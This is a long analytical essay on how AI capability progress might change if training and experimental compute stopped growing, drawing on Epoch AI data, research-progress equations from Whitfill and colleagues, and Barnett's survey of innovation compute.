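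Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates for proprietary models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best late model. They list its training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the C ≈ 6ND rule only if N includes all 671 billion parameters. The model uses just 37 billion for each token, so its real training compute was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With that correction, compute explains roughly a quarter of the improvement over Llama 2 70B instead of four-fifths. The exact share is unreliable because correcting other mixture-of-experts models would also change the coefficients. DeepSeek was also behind the leaders and could learn from their models.

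The regression for larger models is also evidence against the headline result. Among the 61 models from major developers in the upper half by compute, the compute coefficient falls to 0.47 and the effect of the last period rises to 0.80. Together they imply shared progress equivalent to about 50× as much compute, compared with 1.7× for the smaller half. But errors in the compute estimates would lower the coefficient and inflate the 50× figure, and most of these "large" models were far below the frontier.

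Below the frontier, the study's results fit the pattern expected from catch-up gains. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, or 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, whose training compute isn't included in Minitron's total. Microsoft, which is known for training its Phi models on synthetic text, has one of the largest developer advantages, at about 60× relative to small developers. Some of the developers' advantages therefore probably came from stronger models.

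The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. This is a serious omission for a forecast that starts in 2026. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the main factor.

### Large models with similar compute

Epoch's index combines nearly 40 benchmarks and can compare models that were tested on different ones. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Training compute is harder to find. Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores for several models, including GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using those estimates to test whether models of equal compute have improved would be circular, so the table uses only estimates based on hardware,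 cost, or model size and data.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (1.1 to 10 × 10²⁵) | 141.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |

Meta's Llama families give a rough way to convert points into compute. A tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points across the Llama 2 models and about 8 more across the Llama 3.1 models. Each figure is a simple calculation from three models, and nobody knows whether either holds for reasoning models.

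Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the closest thing to a test of whether frontier models can improve without more training compute. Grok 4 used about 9% more compute than Grok 3 and scored 7.8 points higher less than five months later. That gain is equivalent to using 3× to 10× more compute. Some of it may have come from a one-off reduction in waste, since both training runs were probably inefficient.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which scored 147.1. Tripling compute would account for 4 to 7 of the 21 points between GPT-4 and o3. The rest is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.7× to 11× a year.

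This is the best evidence that the frontier can keep advancing for two years with only modest growth in the final training run. The calculation is rough because o3's training compute is uncertain and o3 does far more computation per answer than GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Most of the improvement came late. Llama 3.1 405B was barely ahead of GPT-4 after 16 months, and its extra training compute could explain the whole difference.

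### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure for either model.

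Epoch's explanation is that reasoning training changed where compute was most useful. Until September 2024, labs typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, and cost far less because post-training was still small. In Epoch's illustration, a lab spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from a few benchmarks.

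OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. But a larger model takes more time and compute to work through practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and training problems. It was also under pressure to release something soon. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

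On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. By the Llama conversion, this 12.4-point gain is equivalent to between 6× and 37× more compute, although GPT-5 probably started with less compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7 two months before GPT-4.5 came out, so the frontier rose by only 7.3 points between o1 and GPT-5.

GPT-4.5 also shows that better pre-training methods alone had contributed little. It scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 with about ten times the compute, and the Llama conversion predicts a gain of 8 to 15 points from that increase in compute alone. tmychow used a different calculation and similarly found GPT-4.5 on or slightly above the trend expected from scale.

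Reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and estimates that the additional training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training GPT-4o. o1 scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4o. Some of that gain comes from skills o1 learned in the additional training, and some comes from the longer computation it does for each answer.

In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version that answers directly scored 139.0, and the one that reasons first scored 144.8. This suggests that long reasoning adds roughly 6 points, although the two versions also had different post-training. Using even more compute on each answer, as OpenAI's Pro versions do, seems to help less. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5.

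Some of the gain from reinforcement learning can't be repeated under a cap on training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months. From then on, a lab with a fixed total could increase it only by cutting pre-training. The lab could still improve the training problems and the algorithms, but it could no longer make easy gains by moving compute into a stage that had received little. In September 2025, Epoch AI similarly expected the growth in reinforcement learning compute to last not much more than another year, and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

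### Gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

At a much smaller scale, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, took about the same amount. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. At equal compute, it would have been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as many as GPT-3, with about a fiftieth of the active parameters.

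Epoch's estimate of 2× to 5× a year comes from comparing the two models on MMLU. The two are very far apart on the index. Gpt-oss-20b scored 136.8, almost as high as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at 104.6 (uncertainty range 80 to 112).

This large rise in capability with no rise in training compute may overstate the gains a flat-compute forecast should expect. OpenAI had much stronger models by 2025 and could have used their outputs to train gpt-oss-20b, but it hasn't disclosed the training data. If it did use them, some of the model's ability came from training runs that its own 3 × 10²³ FLOP doesn't include.

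If every training run had been capped at GPT-3's size in 2020, researchers would have had no larger models to use as teachers, to filter data, or to write practice problems.

Distillation is less of a problem for the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 than for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 to produce training data for GPT-5, and if we count the teacher's compute, GPT-5 would then have used more compute than GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 is well ahead of GPT-4.5, so imitation alone can't explain the gain. Imitation could explain a lot of gpt-oss-20b's performance, because that model was behind OpenAI's best models when it came out.

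Gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, and GPT-3 did not. GPT-3 also predates the Chinchilla correction, a gain that today's labs can't make again.

### The index through 2026

The frontier has continued to rise. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year, while models that don't reason have gained 6.

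Nobody outside the labs can say how much of the recent rise came from larger training runs. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP contains no closed model from 2026, and there is no public estimate for Astra or the 2026 Claude models. When it has no direct estimate, Epoch usually infers training compute from a model's scores, but this doesn't work for reasoning models, because computation at answer time also raises their scores. The method may be inaccurate for other models too. It gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about half the lowest figure implied by estimates of the model's chips and training time.

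If the Llama conversion is roughly right and the training compute of the best models kept growing 5× a year, compute added between 5.5 and 10.6 points a year to the index. That leaves 3.4 to 8.5 of the 14 points for better methods, better data and longer reasoning. At that rate, compute could explain all 14 points only if a tenfold increase were worth 20 points, more than in either Llama family. If compute grew more slowly, the other sources contributed more.

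Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data was the most likely reason. This supports the higher end of the range, at least for 2025, but it is weak evidence about later models, which may have used much larger training runs. A steady gain of 14 points a year could come from rapid progress in methods with flat training compute, or from slower progress in methods with fast-growing compute. Only in the first case would gains continue at the same rate under a compute cap.

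### Research compute kept growing

None of these comparisons tests a general compute freeze. While the final training runs of the best models grew slowly, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller.

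GPT-4.5's final training run was a small part of OpenAI's total spending. Epoch's figures for chips, training time and rental prices imply that the run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. OpenAI could hold its spending on final runs flat and still test many more ideas every year.

The efficiency gain of 2.7× to 11× a year between GPT-4 and o3 includes whatever the extra experiments contributed, so it is evidence about what happens when only the final run's compute is capped. Epoch AI believes that a shortage of compute for experiments was one reason OpenAI didn't scale up GPT-5's post-training further, so this compute was already a constraint in a year when the budget for it was growing fast.

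## Research progress when experimental compute stops growing

If compute for both experiments and final training runs stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow to the extent that it had depended on more and bigger experiments.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give equations for estimating the slowdown in research progress. They apply the equations to slower growth in compute, but the equations also cover a complete stop.

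### From compute growth to horizon growth

They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The first equation links this horizon Y to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

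C is training compute, A is the efficiency factor and F is some smooth function. Writing g for a growth rate, this becomes

g_Y = γ × (g_A + g_C)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. These growth rates use natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.265 a year means a factor of e^1.265, or about 3.5×.

The second equation describes research. It comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

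dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling compute makes research twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises, so that the same experiments give a smaller percentage improvement.

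For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This is the steady state, in which

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

In this model, steady algorithmic progress requires experimental compute E to grow exponentially. If E grows more slowly, ideas get harder to find faster than the added compute can offset, and g_A falls until the two balance again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing at its recent pace, so they ignore the transition.

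Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total R&D compute R. Then g_E and g_C both equal g_R, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

If γ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The inference that γ has been constant is based on OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' horizons both having grown roughly exponentially. The compute figures, which cover 2018 to 2025, are partly reconstructed from OpenAI's tax filings.

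Two straight-line trends can't show that one causes the other, because OpenAI's staff and the volume of outside research it could draw on also grew over the same years. The causal claim comes from the second equation, which treats experimental compute as the only input to research. The paper calls this assumption contestable, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case in which automated research makes it fail.

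### What Llama and Qwen can test

If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same methods at different sizes, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

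A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, leaving the biggest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The resulting γ is 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

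The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, which is encouraging, but it includes only two model families, and neither contains reasoning models. It also tests only F, the link from effective compute to horizon. A straight line would be just as likely if algorithmic progress did not depend on experimental compute. The second equation, which the fit does not test, matters more for a forecast in which experimental compute stops growing.

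The same slope, γ, gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing past horizon growth by γ gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves about 3.5× a year (1.265 in natural log units), with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37× (0.667 to 3.614). This estimate is closer to the rate of progress at the frontier than estimates from the cheapest models at each capability level, because METR mostly tests leading models and the calculation tracks their rising capability. It also includes post-training. But it still counts one-off gains such as the Chinchilla correction, and a slope estimated from Llama and Qwen models may be wrong for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

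### A slowdown in OpenAI's spending

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030, and that the amount of computation each dollar buys would keep increasing at its 2018–2025 rate. In this forecast, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

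Models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown, a delay of four years. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because models reach them later, after more years of slower growth. Milestones that models reach before 2028 are hardly delayed.

These delays could be too short. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, their model fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The forecast is very sensitive to whether γ falls with compute, and data from two model families are barely enough to establish that it does.

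Newer data suggest that the baseline may instead be too slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. Unless compute growth accelerated in proportion, the ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth isn't constant, perhaps because reasoning training brought a large gain from little compute. The paper's calendar dates are therefore less useful than its equations. The slowdown it projects also hasn't started yet, given that OpenAI's compute budget tripled for 2026.

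### When growth stops completely

Researchers can still make progress for a while after their compute stops growing. The proportional rule predicts that the horizon would stop rising at once, because the rule describes only the steady state. The second equation, before the steady-state simplification, gives the path to that state. Whitfill and colleagues don't work out this case, so the figures below are simple arithmetic from their equations.

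With E fixed, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is the rate of progress when the freeze begins. The paper's g₀ is 1.265. For λ/β it uses 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Only the ratio has an estimate, so λ needs an assumption. Setting λ = 1 makes β about 1.05.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency, relative to the start | Rate of progress at that point | Efficiency on the old trend |
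|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 3.5× a year | 1× |
| 1 | 2.2× | 1.7× a year | 3.5× |
| 2 | 3.4× | 1.4× a year | 13× |
| 5 | 6.9× | 1.2× a year | 558× |
| 10 | 12.5× | 1.1× a year | 310,000× |

Because β is close to 1, efficiency rises by nearly the same amount each year, about 1.2 times its starting level. That increase more than doubles efficiency in the first year but adds only about 20% in the fifth.

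In logarithmic terms, the five-year gain is 31% of the gain on the old trend. This fraction doesn't depend on how fast algorithms were improving before the freeze. In the steady state, β × g₀ equals λ × g_E, where g_E is the earlier growth rate of experimental compute, so the fraction over T years is

ln(1 + λ × g_E × T) / (λ × g_E × T)

With the values above, g_E is 1.33, or about 3.8× a year. A forecaster who thinks the frontier advances only 2× a year can apply the same 31% and get a 2.9× gain over five years instead of 32×. The 31% measures only the slowdown in research, so the starting rate should already exclude catch-up gains and gains that depended on growing training runs.

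The result depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.5, the gain over five years is 16× instead of 6.9×, or 44% of the old gain in logarithmic terms. If λ is 0.25, it is 41×, or 59%. A lower λ with the same ratio also means a lower β, so the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly and the freeze takes longer to slow progress. There is no good estimate of λ on its own. Ho and Whitfill say that the data can't determine the two exponents separately, and that earlier estimates put the exponent on research inputs above 1, which they find unrealistic. A value below 1 seems more plausible, because running twice as many experiments at once will produce more duplicates and test more bad ideas.

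The ratio could also be wrong. It comes from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022, but OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. If slower-growing inputs produced the same progress, returns to research are higher than 0.95. With a ratio of 1.5 and λ = 1, five years of flat experimental compute would bring a 12× gain.

These corrections improve the outlook, but not enough to restore the old trend, since even 41× is far below 558×. To get close to the trend, most progress would have to come from something other than experimental compute.

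### More researchers with the same chips

The obvious candidate is labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace experimental compute with a mixture of compute and staff, E^(1−s) × L^s, where L is the number of researchers and s is labour's share. If compute stops growing but hiring continues, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

g_A = (λ/β) × s × g_L

The estimate assumes a labour share of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6× a year, which is 0.47 in natural logs. The logarithmic growth rate is then 0.95 × 0.67 × 0.47 = 0.30, or about 1.35× a year. This is roughly a quarter of the former logarithmic rate, and the horizon would double about every five years.

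But the paper appears to have the share the wrong way round. It takes 0.67 from Ho and Whitfill as labour's share, but in their essay 0.67 is compute's share. They start from OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts compute at 59% of the total. Including equity, counting only research staff and using a broader range of research spending raises this to about 75%, and 0.67 is the average of the two figures. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its contribution at the margin, so labour's share should be 0.33.

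With that share, efficiency growth settles at 1.16× a year and the horizon takes about ten years to double. The error made little difference in the paper, which used the number to show that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When compute stops growing, however, labour is the only input still growing, so halving its share halves the long-run rate.

Ho and Whitfill also use faster staff growth, about 2.3× a year. With the one-third share, this brings the long-run rate back to 1.3×. Neither hiring rate would be likely to last. At 1.6× a year, a lab would have more than ten times as many researchers after five years, and each would have less than a tenth as much compute as a researcher had at the start. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same investment drives hiring and computing, so both would probably slow together.

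The next table compares five-year outcomes with λ = 1. Its figures again come from simple arithmetic on the paper's values, and training compute is fixed in every row except the first.

| Scenario | Efficiency after five years | Time horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experimental compute keep growing | 558× | 380× |
| Only the final run stops growing | 558× | 18× |
| Both stop, staff grow 1.6× a year, labour share 0.67 | 15× | 3.4× |
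| Both stop, staff grow 1.6× a year, labour share 0.33 | 9.8× | 2.8× |
| Both stop, no contribution from extra staff | 6.9× | 2.4× |

If only the final training run's compute stops growing, the horizon's doubling time roughly doubles, from 7 months to 14 or 15. If experimental compute stops growing too, progress slows far more. The last three rows are similar because hiring makes little difference within five years, but they diverge later. Reaching a horizon ten times longer would take about 12 years with the larger labour share, 21 with the smaller, and over 150 with no contribution from staff.

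A lab could offset part of the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If a regulator froze total R&D compute and a lab raised the share for final training from 10% to 50%, the final run would be five times as large and experiments would shrink by 44%. After five years, effective compute would be 22 times its starting level instead of 6.9 times, and the horizon would be 4 times its starting length instead of 2.4 times. The lab could do this only once, and a cap on the size of the final run would prevent it.

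The labour calculation also assumes that extra staff always help, however little compute each one has. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave different results. In one, compute and labour are substitutes, so a lab short of chips could compensate by hiring. In the other, which accounts for the need to run experiments near frontier scale, they are strong complements, so hiring would contribute less as compute ran short.

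The second version seems closer to how frontier labs work, since methods that help small models often fail in large ones. But incomplete records from four companies aren't enough to show which version is right. The answer also determines how much AI systems could add as research labour, and their number could grow much faster than any lab can hire people.

### Does compute really limit research?

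AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that the time needed for experiments would hold progress back even with abundant labour, but that better-designed and smaller experiments could get significantly more out of the same compute. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about the same constraint, saying that his company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" (quoted by Sanderson and colleagues).

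Records of past inventions support the opposite conclusion. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Nine needed almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could confirm this without training a full model.

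Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute cap. About half would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion gives every innovation equal weight, though some are far more valuable than others. The next table shows the compute in Barnett's list alongside the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured or assumed.

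| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.67× to 1.87× |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 846× over the LSTM at 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.44× |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP | Nearly 10× at 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
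| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2× for mixture-of-experts models in general, probably too low |

The transformer is far more valuable than anything else on the list, and it was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop. A strict cap would have allowed it but not the Chinchilla study. Weighting the innovations by value therefore makes the answer depend on whether the next big idea needs little compute, like the transformer, or a lot, like the Chinchilla scaling laws, rather than simply reversing Barnett's conclusion. The compute used to develop the transformer also understates how much was needed to show its full advantage, because the original experiments were far too small to do so.

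The count also includes many innovations that would matter little if compute stopped growing. In Barnett's list, 21 of the 36 innovations took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but 12 of those 21 are faster ways to do the same calculations, often by spreading them over many chips. They made large training runs practical but didn't reduce the number of operations a model needs. Of the 23 innovations that do change the calculation, only 9 took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

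Only four of the 14 innovations from 2023 or later took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Three of these are ways to divide training among chips, and the fourth mainly saves memory when a model runs. None of the four obviously lowers the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Half of the full list is therefore a generous estimate of what researchers could find today under such a tight cap.

But a freeze at today's level would allow far more compute than that cap. The most expensive entry took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, which the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform in about ten minutes at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek, a smaller lab, produced five of the entries, and the published experiments behind them took a total of 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of the final training run of DeepSeek-V3.

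So a lab could still run experiments like these during a freeze, but only a limited number, and progress would slow if each new discovery needed more compute than the last. Barnett finds some sign of this. Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). If this trend continued and a lab's experimental compute stayed fixed, after five years the lab would have enough compute for only about a hundredth as many innovations a year. The ideas equation predicts a much smaller fall, to about an eighth of the starting rate of progress.

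The trend probably exaggerates how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers with bigger clusters run bigger experiments whether or not they need to, and Barnett finds that the compute used to develop an innovation rises with the hardware available. He expects researchers under a compute cap to test ideas at smaller scale and abandon failures earlier. They might also choose different ideas, including some that nobody pursued while compute was plentiful.

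The published figures leave out most of the cost of research. They exclude failed ideas and the later work to check that a method still helps in a large run. They also cover only open models and pre-training, so they omit the reinforcement learning behind recent gains. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside final runs in 2024, which suggests that the omitted cost is very large, although some of that money paid for synthetic data.

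Ho and Whitfill propose a better test, which would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare what they discover. A trial with small budgets could help estimate λ, whose value can change the five-year gain in the calculation above from 6.9× to 41×. Testing whether the discoveries also work at the frontier would take a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

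## Arrival dates when training compute is frozen

A forecaster can estimate the wait for a milestone by dividing its distance, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, by the orders of magnitude gained each year. If training compute stops growing, the yearly gain shrinks and the wait gets longer. Measuring the distance and the gain consistently is difficult because some of the quoted gains never improved frontier models.

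### The gap calculation

When training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. A milestone three years away at that rate is 3.5 OOMs away. If training compute stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, reaching the milestone takes 7.4 years.

This calculation treats the whole 3× as progress at the frontier. If the surviving fraction is only s, the frontier was rising by 0.70 + 0.48s OOMs a year, and three more years of that trend cover a shorter distance. The wait with flat training compute is therefore

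years = 3 × (0.70 + 0.48s) / (0.48s)

The projection has to exclude catch-up gains from both the trend and the flat-compute case, because those gains moved the frontier either in both scenarios or in neither. The table makes this correction for two quoted rates. The flat-spending column assumes that the largest training run grows 1.49× a year as chips get cheaper.

| Quoted rate | Surviving fraction | Distance in OOMs | Years, flat training compute | Years, flat spending | Years if catch-up comes out of the flat case only |
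|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 3× | 0.5 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| 3× | 0.25 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 29.6 |
| 10× | 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| 10× | 0.25 | 2.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 20.4 |

These figures are simple arithmetic, not a forecast from any source. If spending stays flat, cheaper chips account for more than half of the remaining growth in the row that retains the least progress.

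The last column shows the effect of an easy mistake, measuring the distance with catch-up gains included but projecting progress over it without them. At a quoted 3× and a surviving fraction of 0.25, this adds nine years to the wait. The reverse mistake, removing catch-up gains from the trend but crediting the flat-compute case with the full 3×, would shorten the wait to about five years.

The longer waits are correct if the distance comes from something other than the trend. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. If such an estimate put the milestone 3.5 OOMs away and s were 0.25, the wait with flat training compute would be 29.6 years. But the wait with growing compute would also be longer, at 4.3 years instead of three, so the freeze would still slow progress by the same factor of 6.9.

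A quoted rate of 10× a year with a quarter surviving gives a wait of 11.4 years, almost the same as the 11.8 years from a quoted 3× a year with half surviving. In both cases the frontier advances by about 1.75× a year at fixed compute. The date depends only on this fixed-compute rate, so a forecaster who could measure it directly would not need to know the surviving fraction. Forethought derived a surviving fraction of one-half at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would give the 11.8 years at a quoted 3×, but that fraction doesn't carry over to frontier-sized runs.

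### How much compute growth is in the trend?

The calculation also depends on training compute having grown 5× a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If the trend behind a forecast comes from years of slower compute growth, a freeze reduces the projected rate of progress by less.

In the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3, compute contributed at most 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, while efficiency rose by an estimated 2.7× to 11× a year. At those rates, a milestone three years away on trend would take only 3.7 to 4.6 years with flat training compute.

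Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes a rounder split, with half of recent progress coming from more compute and half from better software. Software here includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning and computation at answer time. Stopping compute growth doubles the wait from three years to six, provided that all the software gains advance the frontier and research doesn't slow down.

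With training compute frozen, a three-year wait could become anything from under four years to more than twenty, mostly because forecasters disagree about what produced the gains of 2025 and 2026. The delay should be long if those gains came from big training runs, but short if they came from better data and reinforcement learning and labs can keep finding improvements of that kind.

### Freezing experiments as well

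All of these figures are based on research continuing at its old speed, so they describe a cap on the final training run only. If compute for experiments also stops growing, a further deduction is needed for slower research. Unlike the deduction for catch-up, this one applies only to the flat case, because research ran at full speed while compute was growing.

Under the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with the same values as before (λ = 1, λ/β = 0.95 and staff growing 1.6× a year), the 7.4-year wait in the first row of the table becomes 23 years if labour's share of research is 0.67 and 42 years if it is 0.33. If staff numbers don't grow, the wait exceeds 4,000 years.

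The last number is unreliable because it extends a simple equation far beyond its data and assumes λ = 1, the pessimistic end of the range considered earlier. Still, it shows that a forecast for a cap on the final run is a poor guide to the effects of a general freeze.

### The AI Futures Model

A fuller projection has to let research speed, staff and the contribution of AI systems change over time, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

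The model's inputs are a lab's human workforce and its compute, which it divides in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. Human and AI coders together supply the coding labour.
3. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many useful experiments the lab can run.
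4. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), gives research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, by less and less as ideas get harder to find.

For the third step, with E for experimental compute and L for coding labour, the formula is

experiments = (α × E^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 reflect diminishing returns to each input, and the central estimate of ρ is −0.155. A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other, so a lab that keeps adding coders eventually runs short of compute to test their code. One of the model's developers estimates that extra coding labour alone can increase research effort at most 15-fold.

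For the fifth step, the model uses the same ideas equation as Whitfill and colleagues, with research effort in place of experimental compute.

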